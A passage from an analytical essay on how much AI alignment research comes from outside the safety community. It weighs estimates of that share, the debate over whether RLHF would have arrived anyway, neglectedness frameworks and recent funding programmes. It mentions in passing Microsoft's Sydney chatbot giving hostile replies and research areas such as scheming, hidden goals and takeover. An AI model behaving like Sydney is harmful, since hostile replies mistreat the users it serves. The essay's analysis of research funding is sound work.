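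A grid should also leave out combinations that nobody could justify. Linde and colleagues describe an analysis that ran 3.6 billion combinations on political science research and seemed to show that the research findings weren't robust. A critic objected that many of the combinations violated basic statistical assumptions, and the results became more stable without most of them. A study of alignment should exclude the combination that defines both membership and relevance by concern about advanced AI, because the outside share is then always zero.

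A large grid is hard to read, so Linde and colleagues propose drawing it as a decision tree, keeping only the choices that change the answer most. For the invented sample, the first branches would be the weighting and membership rules. Readers could follow the branch for the rules they accept to find the resulting outside share and its sampling range. The full grid and the data behind it can go in an appendix.

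### The existing estimates side by side

The published figures for the outside share differ widely, partly because they are shares of different things. The table includes two figures calculated earlier from other people's data and the illustrative version of Leech's model, since he didn't publish a single share.

| Estimate | Outside share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel's database, 2020 | 39% | Technical papers motivated by concern about transformative AI |
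| Conference tracker, 2019–2026 | 74% | Safety papers at three conferences |
| ETO's articles, with Riedel and Deibel's organisations as inside | Nearly 99% | Papers on safety, broadly defined |
| History of seven techniques in use | 29–56% | Steps in their development, a measure of influence |
| Leech's model, illustrative inputs | 9–50% | Discounted effort, standing in for value |
| Shlegeris, 2020 | About 30% | Value, in his own judgement |

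The tracker's 74% and Shlegeris's 30% can both be right. If outsiders write 74% of the papers and produce 30% of the value, the average outside paper is worth 85% less than the average inside paper, which is within the range of discounts people have argued for. However, the two figures cover different years, and Shlegeris wasn't judging only conference papers.

If we apply Leech's 80% discount to the tracker's outside papers, they account for 36% of the value. But he chose that discount for work in neighbouring areas, whereas the tracker's papers are already about safety. A 50% discount would raise the outside share to 59%.

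The estimates of the outside share of papers use thousands of records, while those of the outside share of value rest on the opinions of a few people. Leech and Shlegeris both wrote before developers began using preference training in ordinary chatbots, and neither rated individual results without knowing who had produced them. The evidence that more than half of the papers come from outside the community is therefore much better than the evidence for any particular share of value.

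## What the share means for funding, hiring and research choices

A donor deciding what to fund needs to know the marginal value of a grant, meaning what the next dollar would add. The outside share, even if measured accurately, is an average over work already done, so it isn't enough to make that decision. Vaccines have prevented a lot of illness, but a charity adds almost nothing by vaccinating children the government was about to vaccinate anyway.

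How much outside work lowers the value of more inside work depends on how the two fit together. Suppose first that they are substitutes, so that enough outsiders could do anything a safety researcher does. Let I be the amount of inside work and O the amount of outside work, in units of equal value. If every doubling of the total brings the same gain, then

value = ln(I + O).

Writing s for the outside share, O / (I + O), the gain from doubling inside effort is

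ln((2I + O) / (I + O)) = ln(2 − s).

With no outside work, the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. With an outside share of 75%, it is ln 1.25, or about 0.22, so outside work cuts the gain by about two thirds.

Now suppose that the two are complements, and neither is much use without the other. A simple version is

value = ln(I × O) = ln I + ln O.

Doubling inside effort then adds 0.69 regardless of the outside share. In a stricter version, value depends only on whichever kind of work is scarcer, so adding inside work brings the full gain until outside work becomes the bottleneck. Beyond that point, more inside work adds nothing.

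Both cases occur in alignment. For most of the seven techniques traced earlier, an outsider supplied the mechanism and safety researchers applied it to chatbots, so their contributions look like complements. Outside and safety work on making image classifiers handle unfamiliar data look more like substitutes, since hospitals and carmakers need this too.

The share also leaves out the size of the field. An outside share of 75% could mean 100 insiders and outside work equivalent to 300 more, or 10,000 insiders and outside work equivalent to 30,000 more. If the two kinds of work are substitutes, one more insider adds about 1/400 to the total in the first case and about 1/40,000 in the second.

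### Would RLHF have arrived anyway?

The value of a project also depends on what other people would have done without it. Alignment researchers have argued about this most over RLHF. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on it at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) against some people in the safety community who thought it had done harm by making AI more profitable and so bringing dangerous systems closer. His main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum.

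Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. His team started before it mattered commercially, and others would have done it once it did. Starting early let people move on sooner to the problems RLHF doesn't solve. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. As for the harm, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

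Habryka thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. He argued that if RLHF had been bound to arrive, other companies should already have been using it, but the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't count Schulman as independent evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety.

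They also disagreed about how much RLHF had improved the product. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, and that training it to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, then became notorious for hostile replies, and another writer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded from this that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. Christiano thought the problem was poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

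Christiano was probably willing to accept the $10 billion figure once he understood it as 2% to 5% of all AI investment. He estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks.

Habryka was right to look for independent teams, but their absence in 2022 is weak evidence that RLHF would never have been developed otherwise, because we would also expect it if companies were waiting until they needed the method. Outsiders had published the same basic approach in 2012, so somebody else would probably have combined it with deep networks, though it is harder to say how long that would have taken.

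The counterfactual value of a piece of work depends on how long it would have been delayed if someone else had to do it. Suppose a method is worth one unit a year for ten years, with an 80% chance that somebody else would have developed it two years later and a 20% chance that nobody else would have within the ten years. Its expected counterfactual contribution is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6 units out of 10. More than half of that comes from the less likely case, in which nobody else develops it. A donor should therefore ask whether anyone else would do the work within a decade, as well as who is likely to do it next.

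Christiano also complained that if Habryka's way of assigning effects were applied to everything that influenced AI investment, it would explain far more variation than there was. A reader answered that counterfactual contributions can add up to more than the total, for example when a technique needs two steps. This doesn't matter for a donor deciding on one grant, who only has to compare what would happen with and without it.

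### Why 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies three factors to estimate how much good an extra person would do. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Neglectedness is how few resources go towards it now. Solvability is the fraction of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve.

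When 80,000 Hours assesses how neglected a problem is, it usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people who are deliberately trying to solve the problem. It recognizes that this can leave out most of the relevant work. For example, few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, but most of the progress probably comes from the much larger body of other biomedical research. 80,000 Hours leaves out indirect effort because it is hard to measure and even harder to adjust for usefulness. Its assessment of solvability is meant to make up for the omission, because doubling direct effort will solve less of the problem if outsiders have already tried many of the promising approaches.

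This works as long as the person doing the scoring remembers the correction and makes it only once. Suppose that 100 insiders and outsiders worth another 300 are doing work of the same kind, and that value is ln(I + O) as before:

| How a donor counts | Gain from doubling | People counted | Gain per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effort only, with solvability corrected | 0.22 | 100 | 0.0022 |
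| All effort, in both factors | 0.69 | 400 | 0.0017 |
| Direct effort only, with no correction | 0.69 | 100 | 0.0069 |
| All effort, with solvability corrected as well | 0.22 | 400 | 0.0006 |

One more insider actually adds 0.0025. The first two methods come fairly close to this, the third gives nearly three times the correct value, and the fourth gives less than a quarter of it. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, omitting the correction raises alignment's score by about one point. That could change which of two causes ranks higher only if their scores were already close.

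Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied to Leech's estimate of the academic contribution that most causes get indirect help, so it should lower alignment's rank among causes only if alignment gets more of it than others do. Leech accepted this but thought the absolute amount mattered too, because people planning safety research need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them.

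A solvability score combines a problem's difficulty with the amount of help it gets, so a donor can't tell from the score why a problem rates low. One problem may score low because nobody knows how to approach it, and another because many people are already solving it. A donor might fund long-term work on the first and leave the second alone. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has no general way to account for future effort.

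*Against neglectedness* raises a different objection, that the framework doesn't suit causes where progress does little good until all the parts are in place. Alignment may be one of them. If preventing an AI takeover requires both robust training and a way to detect hidden goals, a thousand people working on robustness and ten on detection could make the problem look crowded, even though a takeover would remain possible until detection worked too.

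### Filling gaps or drawing outsiders in

One response to a high outside share is to fund what outsiders neglect. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* points out that even a crowded problem can have solutions hardly anyone is pursuing. Control, for example, had far fewer papers in the conference tracker than adversarial robustness, though people may publish work on control elsewhere. 80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for it. Researchers may be avoiding a topic because they tried it and got nowhere.

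By this reasoning, safety researchers should have left RLHF to the companies that needed it for their products, and studied the failures it wouldn't fix. Christiano disagrees because he thinks it is hard to work on the more advanced problems before building the basic solution. Debate and several other ambitious proposals also use parts of RLHF, especially a reward learned from an expensive judge.

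But he concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't succeed with the models of the time, so researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. This is a strong argument for leaving some work to outsiders, because solving an easy problem early helps less if nobody can start on the next one.

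Another response is to get outsiders to work on alignment directly. Suppose 100 outsiders each contribute a fifth as much as an insider, and grants lead them to choose more relevant problems, raising each one's contribution to half. The gain is equivalent to adding 30 insiders. A large discount factor can therefore be a reason to engage with outsiders, if it reflects what they work on rather than a lack of skills that alignment needs.

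The discount also applies to hiring. If a safety team hires someone whose outside work already contributed 0.2 as much to alignment as an insider's, the team gains one insider but the net gain to alignment is only 0.8. If the outside work contributed 0.9 as much, the net gain is 0.1, unless someone else takes over the old job. Safety organisations should therefore recruit from fields where people have useful skills but rarely apply them to alignment, and have less reason to recruit a carmaker's robustness team, whose work already contributes to it.

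Setting shared problems may cost less than either making grants or hiring. Much of machine learning advances through competition on public tests, and a good test lets a computer vision researcher contribute without holding any view about superintelligence. But the test has to measure something that doesn't improve with general capability, and about half of the tests Ren and colleagues examined failed this requirement.

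Because most of the growth in safety papers comes from outside the safety community, the team behind the conference tracker suggests that funders help people who already work on safety do better and more relevant research, and not only try to increase the number of papers and researchers. Making the tracker's roughly 1,700 unlinked papers 10% more valuable would be worth as much as adding 170 more of them.

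The tracker didn't measure quality. Its team wanted to rate each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly and that people could contradict each other. Funders therefore can't use the tracker to judge whether quality is the main shortage, or how to improve it.

### How close to stay to mainstream research

Some people in the safety community don't want closer contact with outsiders. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that the community made a significant mistake by trying so hard to explain itself to machine learning researchers. He uses "ontology" to mean the basic concepts people use to think about a subject. In mainstream machine learning, a designer gave a system its goals by setting a reward function. The idea of telling an AI in English what to do often made no sense within that framework,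 and neither did situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. Language models later made both ideas hard to avoid.

Ngo thinks that translating ideas into mainstream terms took time and sometimes made the ideas worse. His example is "goal misgeneralisation", the name for what happened when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Ngo thinks the real difficulty is that "correct" generalisation from the training levels has no clear meaning, but the name suggests that there was one correct way to generalise. He now thinks less of one of his papers, which explained alignment in the language of deep learning. He still credits mainstream researchers with making alignment researchers more precise and better informed about earlier work.

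One of the attempts he criticises was OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. A commenter says that OpenAI deliberately framed the problem so that machine learning researchers could contribute, but that the work didn't succeed. This is some evidence against the shared-problems approach, but one case can't show whether the framing or the idea itself was at fault.

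Ngo's examples are also ones where the alignment concept succeeded. To judge whether isolation helps, we would need to know how many concepts developed in isolation turned out to be useless. Ngo thinks that much of today's safety community relies on vague ideas such as "scheming", and that the best new concepts come from people far from most of its funding and jobs. If he is right, whether someone is inside the community is a poor guide to whether their thinking is fresh or conventional. Other commenters disagreed with him about who was doing good work, and one dismissed some of the new ideas he admires, about the personas that models adopt, as impossible to disprove.

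Transformer argues for more contact between safety researchers and people outside their community. Safety researchers who mostly know one another can share results in a message instead of waiting months for a conference, but they may also assume something is true because their friends agree. A group of critics has compared research on scheming in AI with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did.

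Safety researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, three main reasons for not publishing in mainstream venues. The people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Ngo's reason is instead to protect new ideas from criticism that comes too early. Both sides could accept a compromise in which researchers develop a concept among themselves but show any firm claim to outsiders before others rely on it.

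A more sweeping objection is that most of this work, inside or outside the safety community, doesn't address the main problem. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett's *PSA* (2026) argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They softened the original title, which had said that almost nobody was working on alignment, and acknowledged that much other safety work aims at the same goal indirectly. Critics replied that interpretability, better supervision and studies of how models generalise may all carry over to more powerful systems. One critic counted a few hundred people doing direct alignment work in this wider sense.

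If Nguyen and Barnett are right, the total amount of useful work is small, but the outside share could be high or low. If 74 of 100 papers come from outside and 5% of each group bears on superintelligence, the outside share of relevant work is still 74%. If 2% of the outside papers and 20% of the inside ones are relevant, it falls to 22%. Someone who cares only about superintelligence therefore has to count the relevant work in both groups before discounting the outsiders.

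### What funders have tried

The largest recent attempt to draw in outsiders is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. Its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers from fields that "may have never considered this topic before". AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of all applications. The funding totalled £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

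Some recipients are the kind of outsiders the project was looking for. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Others were already working on AI safety, such as LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. AISI didn't report how many applicants were new to alignment, the figure that would best show whether the call reached outsiders.

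OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The company said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support ideas researchers could pursue outside the leading labs. AI companies have also begun to offer computing power. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download.

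AISI had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. It now says on the Alignment Project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers from the AISI team that ran the project have joined others from the research group Timaeus to start a non-profit, which they describe in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. They want to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and are investing heavily in automated research.

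In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the value of the Alignment Project's first round. Of this, $52 million depends on hiring and the group's computing needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A small part of the rest will go to alignment research elsewhere. The grant is the funder's largest ever for AI safety, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains that it wants to give generously to teams it believes in. So the largest funding commitment in 2026 went to a central team of specialists, many of them already insiders, rather than being spread among newcomers.

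The Alignment Journal tries to attract outsiders with better peer review. Its founders, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, also helped compile the database of safety papers discussed earlier. *An alignment journal* says they will pay reviewers and have them summarize each paper, and that they hope to connect LessWrong with the wider scientific world. One reader thought the announcement's wording would make ordinary academics feel the journal wasn't meant for them, and the founders promised to adjust it.

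*The Alignment Journal* was inviting selected papers by late summer 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors come from inside and outside the AI safety community, and include a former MIRI researcher and a neuroscientist at University College London. But it seeks theory that could apply to superintelligent systems. It will reject most benchmark papers, as well as interpretability papers that only report what researchers found in a model. It is unlikely to consider work on how people and AI interact, the area that contained all the reward-learning clusters in Toner and Acharya's study. The journal may therefore attract mathematicians and physicists but do little for the roboticists who have already contributed.

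So far, these programmes have mostly produced counts of applicants, grants and editors, and it is too early to expect much else. The journal's founders have promised to publish how long reviews take and how satisfied authors are. AISI could go further by comparing the 60 projects it funded with the 41 it shortlisted and turned down, especially those close to the cut-off, as Azoulay and colleagues did with medical grants. If the rejected researchers publish just as much on alignment, the grants made little difference to how many people work on it.

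The outside share would be a bad measure of success. If AISI counts as a safety funder, an economist who accepts its grant becomes an insider under the funding condition used here. A programme that recruited many outsiders would then lower the measured outside share.

### Decisions at low, middle and high shares

The gains in the table assume that outside and inside work are substitutes. They depend on the outside share of value, and using the share of papers instead can exaggerate the effect of outside work. Applying Leech's 80% discount to outside papers lowers the tracker's outside share from 74% of papers to 36% of value, which raises the gain from doubling inside effort from 0.23 to 0.49. If the two kinds of work are complements, the first two decisions need not change either.

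| Decision | Outside share of value 10% | Outside share of value 40% | Outside share of value 75% | Does the share change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much to give to alignment instead of another cause | Gain from doubling inside effort is 0.64, a cut of 7% | Gain is 0.47, a cut of 32% | Gain is 0.22, a cut of 68% | Yes, unless other causes get as much outside help |
| Whether to add safety researchers to problems that outsiders also study | Usually | Where outsiders are slow or aim at something else | Only for work outsiders are unlikely to do soon | Yes |
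| Whether safety teams should hire people to find and adapt outside methods | A few | Some on most teams | A priority | Yes |
| Whether to fund problems that outsiders neglect, such as detecting hidden goals | If progress seems possible | If progress seems possible | If progress seems possible | No |
| Whether to offer outsiders grants | If the grants change what they work on | If the grants change what they work on | If the grants change what they work on | No |
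| Whether to search other fields before starting a project | Always | Always | Always | No |
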